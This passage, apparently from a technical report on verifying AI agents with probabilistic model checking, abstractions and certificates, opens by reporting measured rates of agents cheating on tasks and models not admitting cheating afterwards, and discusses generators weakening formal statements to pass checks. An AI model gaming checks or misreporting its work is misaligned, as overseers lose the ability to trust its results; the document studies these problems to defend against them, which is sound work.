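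AI agents do take such shortcuts in other work. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, showed agents cheating on ordinary tasks in 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same test. These figures don't measure how often generators weaken formal statements, but even a rate of 0.8 per cent matters when a generator makes thousands of attempts and only the accepted ones reach a person.

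Asking the generator whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model analysed attempted to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

To prevent this, reviewers approve the property, the model and every definition these use, including the label "outage", before the search for a proof starts. The operator stores the approved version where the generator cannot change it, and the checker takes the statement from there instead of from the generator's output. The generator can then submit only a certificate. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way, and audits of Lean proofs likewise compare the proved theorem with the approved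 one.

A failed search may mean that the property is false or the model is wrong, so the statement sometimes does need to change. The generator should be able to propose a change, but the new version has to be reviewed like the old one, and a record of the changes will show whether a limit has gradually risen after repeated failures. In this example, the operator could keep the limit of 0.01 and block "continue", as before, but the reviewers would have to approve the changed model first.

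## Building a smaller model that keeps the guarantee

A model that the reviewers have approved may still be too large to check, because every variable multiplies the number of states. The update model has four states for one server, so ten servers have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, and twenty servers have about a trillion. If engineers add detail by replacing the single degraded state with ten levels of damage, one server has 13 states and ten servers have about 138 billion combinations.

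One remedy is to merge the ten levels back into one state. Whether the resulting bound is true depends on how the modeler defines the merged state.

### Merging ten levels of damage

Suppose "continue" causes an outage with probability 0.02 at level 1, 0.04 at level 2 and so on up to 0.20 at level 10, while "repair" carries a 0.05 risk at every level. When merging the levels, the modeler can keep the interval from 0.02 to 0.20 for "continue" and have the model checker use the worst value in it. The worst case from a working server is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The calculation is the same for intervals estimated from data, although here the probabilities of the merged states are known. If the modeler instead uses the average of the ten values, 0.11, the result is 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011.

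The true worst case depends on how badly a fast install damages the server when it does degrade it:

| Level of damage after "fast" | True worst case | Using the interval | Using the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| all ten equally likely | 0.0116 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| always 1 | 0.0055 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

The interval gives a true bound in every row. The average gives a false one if "fast" always leads to level 10, where the real risk is almost twice as high. The average is also slightly too low when all levels are equally likely, even though 0.11 is then exactly the average risk of "continue". This is because the most harmful choice depends on the level, and only a policy in the full model can take the level into account. At levels 1 to 3, the most harmful choice is to repair the server and start again, which eventually causes an outage with probability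 0.061, while "continue" causes one with probability 0.06 at most. At higher levels, "continue" is more harmful. The merged model leaves out policies that switch between the two, so it underestimates the risk an agent could cause.

The interval can also make the bound loose. If "fast" only ever causes level 1 damage, the bound of 0.02 is more than three times the true value.

### Simulation and bisimulation

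The general condition for a sound merge is called simulation. A small model simulates a large one if the modeler can assign every state of the large model to a state of the small one so that:

- the initial states correspond
- corresponding states have the same labels, such as "outage" or "done"
- for every step the large model can take, the small model can take a matching step from the corresponding state

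In a probabilistic model, a step is a distribution over next states. Two steps match if each state of the smaller model receives the same total probability as the larger model's states assigned to it. At level 3, for example, "continue" leads to an outage with probability 0.06 and to done with probability 0.94. The merged state with the interval can match this step because 0.06 lies between 0.02 and 0.20. The merged state with the average, 0.11, can't match any of the ten levels because none has that outage probability.

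The small model therefore allows everything the large one can do, and possibly more, so limits that hold for every policy in the small model also hold in the large one. These include lower limits, such as a minimum probability of finishing the update. But a violation in the small model may not occur in the large one, because it may depend on behaviour that only the small model has. A designer also cannot use the small model to show that some policy is safe if that policy chooses the value in the interval, because it would choose 0.02 even though the real server may be at level 10.

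Bisimulation requires the match to work in both directions, so neither model can do anything the other can't. Any property that can be stated in the usual logics then holds in both models or in neither, including the existence of a safe policy. The ten levels would meet this condition if "continue" were equally risky at all of them. But measured probabilities are almost never exactly equal, and even 0.199 and 0.200 count as different. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) therefore uses a bisimulation distance, which measures how differently two states behave, and bounds its average over the states.

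### Splitting a state after a false alarm

A merged model that fails its safety property may be too coarse rather than unsafe. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is the standard way to find out:

1. Check the small model. If the property holds, stop.
2. If it fails, take the counterexample and look for it in the large model.
3. If the large model can behave that way too, the property is false.
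4. If not, split the merged state that made the counterexample possible, and start again.

Suppose the limit on the outage probability is 0.015, and a fast install can only cause damage at levels 1 to 5, while a careful one can cause any level. The merged model gives a worst case of 0.02, which exceeds the limit. Its counterexample is a fast install followed by "continue" with an outage probability of 0.20, which would require level 10 damage after a fast install. This can't happen in the large model, so the counterexample is a false alarm. Splitting the merged state into mild damage (levels 1 to 5, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.10) and severe damage (levels 6 to 10, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.20) lowers the worst case to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The model now meets the limit with five states instead of 13.

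An AI system could propose the splits without anyone having to trust it, as long as an ordinary program calculates the intervals from the large model. A bad split would make the bound less precise but not false.

### What connects a learned model to the original

Calculating the intervals by visiting every state is impossible if there are infinitely many states, or if the original is a simulator whose probabilities nobody knows. In such cases, researchers often have a learned component propose the small model. How much it can guarantee then depends on the evidence that connects it to the original:

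| Evidence | What it rules out | What it adds to the trusted base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof for all states | any behaviour of the original that the small model can't match | the solver, and the translation of the original into formulas |
| Bound from samples, with high probability | an average error above the bound, for the policy that produced the samples | the sampling method, and a small chance of an unlucky sample |
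| Measurement only | nothing beyond the tests | the small model itself |

Checking a proof separately can remove the need to trust the solver, but no such check is available for the claim that the samples came from the right policy.

### Abstractions that a solver checks

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, used neural networks to simplify models of physical systems such as a jet engine or a water tank. An equation ẋ = f(x) gives the rate of change in every state x, and f may be too complicated to analyse directly. Their method works in a loop:

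1. A learner trains a small network N to imitate f at sampled states.
2. An SMT solver searches the whole region of interest for a state in which N and f differ by more than a limit ε.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to the samples, along with some nearby states, and trains again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the abstraction is ẋ = N(x) + d, where d can take any value up to size ε.

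If the network predicts that the water rises by 2 centimetres a minute and ε is 0.1, the analysis allows for any rate between 1.9 and 2.1. Every path of the original system is therefore also a path of the abstraction, so the abstraction meets the simulation condition. The network is easier to analyse than f because it divides the region into pieces in which the equations are linear.

Abate and colleagues tested six models, which needed between 6 and 32 pieces, and proved all of them safe over a short time horizon. The established tool Flow* proved only two of them safe, but was much faster on those. The solver took most of the time, and the method works only for systems with few variables. A follow-up, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), adds cruder networks that are constant within each piece and more precise nonlinear ones.

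The same kind of loop can find a bisimulation. In *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, a learner proposes a decision tree that sorts states into classes. An SMT solver then looks for two states in the same class that can't match each other's steps. It returns any such pair to the learner, which adds another layer of decisions if no tree of the current size fits all the pairs. In one example, a program repeatedly subtracts one of two integers, x and y, from the other and stops when x is no longer positive. It has infinitely many states, but three classes are enough: finished runs, unfinished runs where 2x is greater than y, and unfinished runs where it isn't.

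This version of bisimulation ignores how many steps a system spends inside a class. The small model can therefore be used to check whether an outage is possible, but not whether one can happen within five actions. The learner also proposes a ranking function to make sure that a state doesn't stay in its class forever when its partner can leave. The function's value is a whole number that falls with each such delay, so the delays must eventually end.

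On a clock synchronisation protocol with 250 million states, the method took less than a second on average. The model checker nuXmv took 57 seconds to prove that the clocks stay close together, and failed to prove within 500 seconds that they keep synchronising. Some systems have no finite bisimulation of this kind, so the search can't succeed on them. The method also doesn't handle probabilities, so it could not preserve a probability limit of 0.02.

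### Latent models of trained policies

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, often uses simulators that no solver can analyse. For these simulators, researchers build a latent model, in which a neural network called an encoder assigns each state to a latent state and a learned MDP predicts how the latent states change. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) extracts such a model from an already trained policy. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues train the latent model and the policy together. Their agent has to cross a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries.

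They measure the model's error by its transition loss L. For each step, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next latent states. If the model gave "fast" a 0.05 chance of degrading the server instead of 0.10, this would be 0.05. L is the average over the states that the policy visits. The model's predictions of success are then wrong, on average over those states, by at most

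γL / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and a success after n steps counts as only γⁿ.

About 15,000 simulated steps are enough to set an upper limit on L that is only 0.01 above the estimate and holds with 95 per cent confidence. But the resulting bound on the error can be useless. For four policies, the estimates of L were between 0.48 and 0.78. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies L by 99, so the error bounds are between about 48 and 77, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The formula would guarantee an error below 0.1 only if L were below about 0.001.

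The loss estimate is part of the problem. It is 1 minus the average probability that the latent model assigned to the observed outcome, so it rises with randomness as well as with mistakes. A perfect model of "fast" would assign the observed outcome a probability of 0.90 nine times out of ten and 0.10 otherwise, which averages 0.82. Its estimated loss would therefore be 0.18, although its true loss is zero.

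Because the bound is so weak, the evidence for the latent model has to come from measurement. In a test with nine rooms and three lives, the latent model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.43, while simulated runs gave 0.01. The prediction was too high in all five settings that Delgrange and colleagues tested. Discounting also works better for goals than for safety limits. An outage after 100 steps would count as only 0.37 of an outage, so a limit on the discounted probability can leave out most of the harm.

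The bound also depends on the policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends it to new policies that stay close to the one that gathered the data. No action may become more than 1/γ times as likely as before. With γ = 0.99, an action that the old policy chose half the time could be chosen at most 50.5 per cent of the time. The new policy also can't use an action that the old one never chose.

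This restriction matters because merging states can be exact under one policy but not under another. If an agent always repairs a degraded server, all ten levels of damage behave identically, so merging them is exact. If the agent then discovers that "continue" usually works, it will also choose "continue" at level 10, because its latent model can't tell the levels apart. *Deep SPI* reproduces this problem in a small maze with two similar cells. Moving up from the common cell earns a large reward, but moving up from the rare one incurs a far larger penalty. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, merged the two cells and learned a safe policy with a return of about 4.8. The algorithm from Delgrange and colleagues kept the cells separate and earned about 8.

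### Markov chains from a language model's choices

Fixing a policy can shrink a model without any approximation, because states the policy never reaches don't affect its probability of harm. The Markov chains that Gross and colleagues built from language models' choices in a given MDP had between 4 and 691 states. One language model, which reasoned at length before each answer, had not finished a stock-trading task after five hours.

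The smallest chain came from a task where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. With four of the five language models, the agent fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With the fifth, the agent never fell in. The goal is six moves from the start, and a chain with four states is too small to include it, so the agent avoided the holes without ever reaching the goal.

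In a taxi task, a language model gave two replies without a valid action, and the tool substituted a default action. The result applies to the deployed agent only if that agent uses the same default, so the default is part of the trusted base.

### Markov chains from generated text

One can also treat a language model's text generation as a Markov chain. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each state is the text so far, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. With thousands of possible tokens at each step, the full chain is far too large, so the extraction has to prune it.

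*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the most likely tokens at each step until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 80 per cent, or reach a maximum number. The remaining probability goes to an end state. For texts of two to ten tokens, the chains had between 11 and about 260,000 states. In one test, Mistral-7B had a probability of 0.037 of using male-associated words within five tokens of "The player won because". This figure is only a lower limit, because the discarded texts might also contain such words. If every step discards 20 per cent, 67 per cent of the probability is gone after five steps.

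Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, supply the missing upper limit. They discard tokens with a probability below 0.5 per cent, as well as texts that become too unlikely or too long, and keep track of the total discarded probability. If p is the probability of some kind of complete output in the pruned chain and q is the discarded probability, then

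p ≤ true probability ≤ p + q

The lower limit holds because every text in the chain keeps its original probability. The upper limit assumes that every discarded text is of the kind in question.

The method was applied to a small language model that plans manufacturing steps. The chains averaged 18 states for the version trained on the most data and 934 for the version trained on the least. For a molecule generator with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, they averaged 13,150 states, and the largest had 37,397. Building one of the molecule generator's chains took about eight minutes on a laptop, and checking it took less than a minute.

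For a safety property, only the upper limit matters. The best-trained planner never put the manufacturing steps in the wrong order in any text that the pruned chain kept, so p is 0. But q averages 0.026, so the probability of a wrong order is only guaranteed to be at most 0.026 on average. Spieker and colleagues warn that a zero in the pruned chain doesn't prove that a violation is impossible.

Refinement can reduce q by restoring the discarded branches with the highest probability. After five rounds, the median q for the best-trained planner fell from 0.027 to 0.021. Far lower pruning thresholds still left about 0.019 of the probability discarded, spread over a great many unlikely texts. The method could therefore find a common failure in this planner, but could not show that a failure happens in fewer than one in a thousand plans.

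Both systems were limited to about 20 tokens. An update agent that writes a page of reasoning before each action could phrase that reasoning in so many ways that almost all the probability would end up in discarded branches.

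## Certificates for finite models

If a model is small enough to check, a list with one number per state can prove a limit on the probability of harm. For the update agent, the list might be 0.03 for working, 0.25 for degraded, 1 for outage and 0 for done. Each number is a claimed upper bound, under every policy, on the probability that a server in that state eventually has an outage.

The checker tests the claim with the Bellman operator, which turns the Bellman equations into a procedure. It takes a list x and returns a new list B(x). The new entry is 1 for a harmful state. For any other state s it is

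B(x)(s) = the largest value, over all actions a in s, of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. As in the Bellman equations, this is the highest weighted average that any action gives. If B(x) is no higher than x in any state, every entry of x is an upper bound on the true probability for its state.

### Checking a list by hand

With 0.03 for working and 0.25 for degraded, the four actions give these averages:

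| State | Action | Average after the action | Entry for the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| working | fast | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.03 |
| working | careful | 0.49 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0172 | 0.03 |
| degraded | repair | 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0785 | 0.25 |
| degraded | continue | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.25 |

No average exceeds the entry for its state. Servers in done and outage stay in those states, so their entries don't change. The checker accepts the list.

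Now suppose somebody submits 0.01 for working and 0.20 for degraded. "Fast" gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, which is more than 0.01, so the checker rejects the list. In this case the claim is also false, since the true worst case is 0.02.

Both checks use only the model and the list, so the results are the same whether a model checker, a language model or an attacker wrote the numbers.

A list of true upper bounds can still fail the check. If the list has 0.02 for working and 0.25 for degraded, both bounds are correct, but "fast" gives 0.025 for working, which exceeds 0.02. A bound that is higher than necessary for one state can thus make the check fail for another. The exact worst-case probabilities, here 0.02 and 0.20, always pass, so every true bound has at least one valid certificate.

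Some slack in a certificate can be useful. If new tests show that "fast" degrades the server in 12 per cent of runs instead of 10, the exact list fails, because 0.12 × 0.20 is 0.024. The list with 0.03 and 0.25 still passes, because 0.12 × 0.25 is exactly 0.03, so the operator can confirm the old bound for the corrected model without searching for a new certificate.

### Why the check is enough

The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to functions that preserve order. The Bellman operator B preserves order because raising an entry of x never lowers an entry of B(x). A fixed point is a list that B leaves unchanged. B may have several fixed points, and the lowest one gives the true worst-case probabilities. By the theorem, if B raises no entry of a list, then no entry of the lowest fixed point is higher than the matching entry of that list.

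For the update agent, this follows from comparing x with a second list that starts at 0 for every state. The second list starts no higher than x. Applying the operator to both lists preserves their order, and B(x) is no higher than x because x passed the check, so the second list is still no higher than x after one round. The same argument covers every later round.

The model checker usually computes the worst case with these rounds, so the second list approaches the true probabilities. Those probabilities therefore can't be higher than x.

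### Why lower bounds need more

Some claims require a lower bound, such as the claim that every policy finishes the update with probability at least 0.98, or that a proposed limit on outages is false. It is unsound to accept a list as a lower bound just because applying the operator to it lowers no entry.

The check can accept a false lower bound when the target is done instead of outage and the operator keeps the lowest average among the actions. A server in outage stays there, so the average for outage equals the number already listed for it. A list with 1 for every state therefore passes, even though it would mean that a server in outage is certain to finish its update. Loops allow false solutions like this one, and for lower bounds the Knaster–Tarski theorem only rules out lists above the highest fixed point.

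Chatterjee and colleagues exclude the false solutions with a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. The target has rank 0. For any other state with a finite rank, every action must have at least one possible next state with a lower rank. Every policy therefore has some chance of moving to lower and lower ranks until it reaches the target. Only states with finite ranks may have entries above 0.

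| State | Lower bound on finishing | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| done | 1 | 0 |
| working | 0.98 | 1 |
| degraded | 0.80 | 2 |
| outage | 0 | infinite |

Both actions in working can lead directly to done. In degraded, "continue" can lead to done and "repair" to working, so the ranks are valid. The averages are 0.98 for "fast", 0.988 for "careful", 0.931 for "repair" and 0.80 for "continue", each at least the entry for its state. These two checks prove the bound of 0.98 for every policy. The list of ones now fails because outage leads only to itself, so it has no successor with a lower rank.

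A claim that some policy causes harm with at least a given probability can pass every test and still be false if different actions pass different tests. Suppose the agent can also choose "wait", which leaves a working server as it is, and the claim is that some policy has a 0.5 chance of causing an outage. "Wait" preserves the entry of 0.5 for working, and "fast" gives working a finite rank because it can lead to degraded and from there to an outage. But an agent that waits forever causes no outage, and one that chooses "fast" has at most a 0.02 chance of causing one.

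The certificate must therefore pass both tests with the same policy. It can name the policy, or the checker can restrict the ranking function to actions whose average is at least the state's entry. In the example, this leaves only "wait" in the working state, which gives no route to an outage, so the checker rejects the claim.

| Claim | Test for each state | Also needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every policy stays within an upper limit | no action's average is above the entry | nothing |
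| Some policy stays within an upper limit | at least one action's average is not above the entry | nothing |
| Every policy reaches a minimum | no action's average is below the entry | ranks that work for every action |
| Some policy reaches a minimum | at least one action's average is not below the entry | ranks that work for the same actions |

The usual safety property, an upper limit that holds for every policy, has the simplest certificate. Showing that a safe policy exists is just as easy. Suppose the certificate assigns 0.002 to the working state and 0.06 to the degraded state. Then "careful" gives 0.0016 in the working state and "repair" gives 0.0519 in the degraded state. Neither result exceeds the value assigned to its state, so some policy keeps the probability of an outage at or below 0.002.

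### Certificates from a standard model checker

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that these rules are sound for any finite MDP, and generated a checker from the proofs. They also developed certificates for expected costs, such as the average number of actions before a run ends. For the update agent, assigning 2.1 to working and 3 to degraded proves that no policy needs more than 2.1 actions on average. The test adds 1 for the current action to the average value of the next states, and ranks confirm that every policy can finish.

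They then modified Storm to produce certificates in two ways. One uses policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy until no change helps, and does all arithmetic in exact fractions. The exact solution is itself a valid list, so the certificate takes almost no extra work.

The other, interval iteration, applies the operator to a low list and a high list until they nearly meet. If the high list for the update agent starts with 1 everywhere except done, the entry for working falls to 0.50, 0.255, 0.13, 0.067, 0.035 and finally 0.02. Each of these lists is a valid certificate for its own numbers, so the search can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. (With ordinary computer arithmetic, rounding errors can invalidate a list, so the team adjusted the calculation to make this less likely.)

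Chatterjee and colleagues tested both methods on a standard benchmark collection. They added 71 models with non-trivial loops, of the kind that "wait" creates, because the collection had none. Each run had four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes, and had to produce upper and lower bounds within about one part in a million of each other. Together, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 cases, or 89 per cent. Each method solved many cases that the other could not, so neither was better overall.

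| Step | Typical cost |
| --- | --- |
| Producing a certificate by policy iteration | up to 2 times the usual running time |
| Producing a certificate by interval iteration | 1.5 to 4 times the usual running time |
| Producing a certificate, up to 100,000 states | less than a minute |
| Producing a certificate, more than 10 million states | usually no result in 15 minutes |
| Verified checker, up to about 100,000 states | a few seconds |
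| Verified checker, up to about a million states | usually less than 30 seconds |

With policy iteration, running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time in the cases that finished. The checker spends much of its time reading the files, and the code that reads them is not verified. Checking certificates also helped the team find bugs in their additions to Storm. The checker, the proofs and the modified Storm are public as *Artifact* (2025).

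These overheads are small enough that an operator who can model-check a system exactly can usually produce a certificate too. But the certificate has an entry for every state, so it grows with the model. The earlier model of ten servers is small enough to certify directly, but the version with ten levels of damage needs an abstraction first.

### Farkas certificates

An older kind of certificate also covers all four claims. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* derives it from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about pairs of systems of linear inequalities. Exactly one system in each pair has a solution, so a solution to one proves that the other has none.

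For an upper limit that covers every policy, the Farkas certificate is essentially the same list of numbers as before. To prove that some policy breaks the limit, it uses one number for each action in each state, which one can read as the average number of times the policy takes that action. Suppose the limit on outages is 0.01. The certificate gives "fast" the number 1, "continue" 0.10, and the other two actions 0. The checker then makes three tests:

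- The agent acts once in working, and the server starts there once.
- It acts 0.10 times in degraded, and "fast" brings the server there 0.10 times.
- "Continue" causes 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 outages, which is more than 0.01.

The limit is therefore false. This certificate needs no ranking function, because an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. Adding a thousand "wait" actions would make the agent leave and re-enter the working state a thousand more times, but would add no outages.

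Loops are also a problem for claims about the lowest probability. If a policy can stay in a group of states forever, the method must first collapse the group into a single state, and the user needs evidence that the collapse is correct. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides a certificate that these groups were found correctly. The certificate added less than 25 per cent to the running time for about 88 per cent of the models tested, although a few very large models took almost twice as long or timed out.

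They also compared the two approaches on 72 benchmark cases with a single target. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates were faster to compute, since the Farkas method needs another calculation after policy iteration. Their certificates also give bounds for every state, while an ordinary Farkas certificate proves only one bound, for the initial state.

Farkas certificates have the advantage when one policy must meet several requirements at once. Baier and colleagues give the example of a server that must answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. Separate certificates could prove that one policy meets the first requirement and another meets the second, without showing that any policy meets both. Baier and colleagues' method also handles requirements about what happens infinitely often. For many queries certification at most doubled the running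 time, but for some it took far longer.

The zeros in a Farkas certificate can also help an engineer understand a failure. Suppose that, in the model with ten levels of damage, "fast" is equally likely to cause each level. Each level then follows a fast install with probability 0.01, so "continue" at the three worst levels alone contributes 0.01 × (0.20 + 0.18 + 0.16) = 0.0054. If the limit is 0.005, a certificate can have zeros for the other seven levels, and the engineer can ignore them when looking for the cause. Finding the smallest part of a model that exceeds the limit by itself is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases, but there are heuristics for finding small parts that do.

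### One certificate for a range of probabilities

The certificates so far assume fixed probabilities. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) covers a whole range of probabilities with one certificate. It treats the unknown probability as part of the state that stays constant throughout the run, so each entry in the certificate can be a formula that contains the unknown.

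Let p be the probability that "fast" degrades the server, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. A certificate could give working the entry 0.004 + 0.2p and degraded 0.20:

| Action | Average after the action | Entry for the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fast | 0.2p | 0.004 + 0.2p |
| careful | 0.00396 + 0.098p | 0.004 + 0.2p |
| repair | 0.0538 + 0.19p | 0.20 |
| continue | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No average exceeds its entry for any p in the range. If testers measure p as 0.10, the bound is 0.024, slightly above the true worst case of 0.02. If they later correct p to 0.15, the bound becomes 0.034 without another proof. The same unknown can also appear in several rows, which avoids the needlessly loose bounds that separate intervals give.

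This makes the search harder. Mallik and Žikelić write the formula as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use an SMT solver to find coefficients that satisfy every condition. If the claim is that a suitable policy exists, the solver also finds a formula that gives the policy's action for each value of the unknown probabilities.

The method works for models with infinitely many states, but the experiments covered only three versions of a simple random walk with one or two unknown parameters. The task was to sort the parameter values into those for which some policy reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 and those for which no policy can. With the faster of two solvers, the tool sorted at least 85 per cent of the parameter range in under two and a half minutes for each version. When the target was 87.5 per cent, one version timed out after 15 minutes with both solvers. The results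 are therefore a proof of concept, and the method is far from ready for realistic servers.

### What is left for an AI to find

When Storm can solve a model, there is little reason to ask a language model for the numbers in the certificate, because policy iteration finds them exactly. AI is more likely to help with models too large to list state by state, where it could propose a formula for the numbers.

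For example, suppose an agent must update ten independent servers, and the operator wants to limit the probability that any of them goes down. One could add up the servers' individual entries, using 0.02 for each working server and 0.20 for each degraded one, and cap the total at 1. No action raises a server's expected entry, so none raises the expected total, and the total reaches 1 once any server is in outage. This proves a bound of 0.20 when all ten start in the working state, while the true worst case is 0.18. For twenty servers, which have about a trillion combined states, the bound is 0.40 and the true worst case is 0.33. The proof uses the same four averages as the proof for one server.

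Real systems are less tidy, and finding a formula for them may take many attempts. A language model could read the system's code for clues, such as which components share a disk, and suggest terms for the formula. It could also suggest which terms to include in a polynomial for an SMT solver, which might shorten the search. Chatterjee, Baier, Mallik and their co-authors all used conventional algorithms, so their results don't show how often a language model would succeed.

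A formula also takes more work to check than a list. The checker only needs to multiply, add and compare to check a list, but checking a formula means proving an inequality for every state at once. That requires either an SMT solver, which then becomes part of the trusted base, or a proof that a proof assistant can check.

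## Certificates for continuous systems and learned controllers

A room's temperature or a drone's position can take infinitely many values, so a certificate for such a system has to be a function rather than a list of states. The function, written as a formula or a neural network, gives every state a number. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) divides a proof about such a system into a proof rule and a certificate. The rule lists conditions and what follows if some function meets them, and the certificate is a function that does. Mathematicians prove a rule once, but every system needs its own certificate, which researchers now search for with neural networks and language models. Unlike an abstraction, a certificate doesn't require building a finite model first.

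### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The oldest of these rules comes from Aleksandr Lyapunov's nineteenth-century theory of stability. A Lyapunov function V behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. A system that starts close to the resting point then stays close, because V would have to rise for it to get away. If V also falls everywhere except at the resting point, the system settles there.

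For example, a pendulum with friction never gains energy, which proves that it stays near the bottom once it is there. But its energy briefly stops falling each time it changes direction, so energy fails the stricter condition. Using this rule to prove that the pendulum comes to rest requires a slightly different function.

Checking the conditions doesn't require computing any paths. If the system follows ẋ = f(x), then V changes at the rate ∇V(x) · f(x), which is the sum over all variables of V's slope in each variable times that variable's rate of change. For ẋ = −x and V = x², the rate is 2x × (−x) = −2x², which is negative for every x except 0, so the system settles at 0.

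A barrier function B proves safety. It must meet three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every initial state
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state
- B is rising wherever it equals 0

When a system moves continuously, B can't go from positive to negative without passing through 0, where the third condition pushes it back. When a system moves in separate steps, B could jump past 0, so the third condition has to cover every state where B is at least 0 and require that B is also at least 0 in the next state. Some papers reverse the signs, so a reviewer should check which sign means safe before reading a proof.

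### A limit on the probability of harm

If random events give a system even a tiny chance of reaching an unsafe state, it has no barrier function. A supermartingale certificate can still limit that chance. To show that the probability of harm is at most 0.01, a function V must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative
- V is at most 0.01 in every initial state
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state
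- from every state in which V is below 1, the average of V over the possible next states is no higher than its present value

Suppose a server has a backlog of x gigabytes of unprocessed data. Every minute the backlog either halves or grows by 40 per cent, with equal probability. It starts at 1 gigabyte, and the server crashes if the backlog ever reaches 100. The function V = x/100 starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 if the server crashes. The average of 0.5 and 1.4 is 0.95, so V falls by 5 per cent per minute on average. The probability of a crash is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long the server runs.

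The last step uses Ville's inequality. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. The proof is short:

1. Freeze V at the first moment it reaches 1 or more. The frozen quantity still never rises on average, so its average after n steps is at most 0.01.
2. Let p be the probability that V has reached 1 by then. Those runs contribute at least p × 1 to the average.
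3. All other runs contribute at least 0, because V is never negative. So p is at most 0.01.
4. This is true for every n, so it also holds for a run without end.

The lists of numbers that certify finite models work for the same reason, and the betting monitor's limit on false alarms also comes from this inequality.

The tightness of the bound depends on the choice of function. With V = (x/100)^1.4, the average factor per minute is 0.99, which is still below 1, and the starting value is only 0.0016. The same server therefore has a crash probability of at most 0.16 per cent. But this function leaves less room for errors in the model. It fails if the backlog actually grows by more than 41 per cent in a bad minute, whereas x/100 stays valid up to 50 per cent.

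Often the system should reach a goal as well as avoid harm. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and Henzinger, 2023) introduced a certificate for both requirements. Until the system reaches the goal, V must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at every step. V can't fall below 0, so the decrease can't continue forever. If V starts at 0.01, the probability that the system reaches the goal without harm is at least 0.99.

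### A network proposes and a verifier searches for violations

A person can guess V in simple cases, but rarely for a robot controlled by a neural network. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that represent both the policy and the certificate as neural networks. Reinforcement learning produces an initial policy, and the rest works like the loop for neural abstractions. A learner trains the certificate on sampled states, penalizing each violated condition, and a verifier searches the whole state space for violations to add to the training data. In each new round, the learner adjusts both the policy and the certificate. Once the verifier finds no violations, the guarantee holds for the policy. The loop may never end, because another round of training can make the certificate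 worse.

Because there are infinitely many states, the verifier divides the state space into small cells and tests one point in each. It extends the result to the rest of the cell using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. If the average change in V has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and every state in the cell is within 0.001 of the tested point, then an average fall of more than 0.01 at that point guarantees that V falls on average throughout the cell.

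The average is hard to compute because nobody knows a general formula for the expected value of a neural network's output. The verifier therefore also divides the possible random disturbances into cells, multiplies the highest value V could take in each cell by that cell's probability, and adds the results. This sum may overestimate the average but never underestimates it, so the error can only make the verifier reject a valid certificate.

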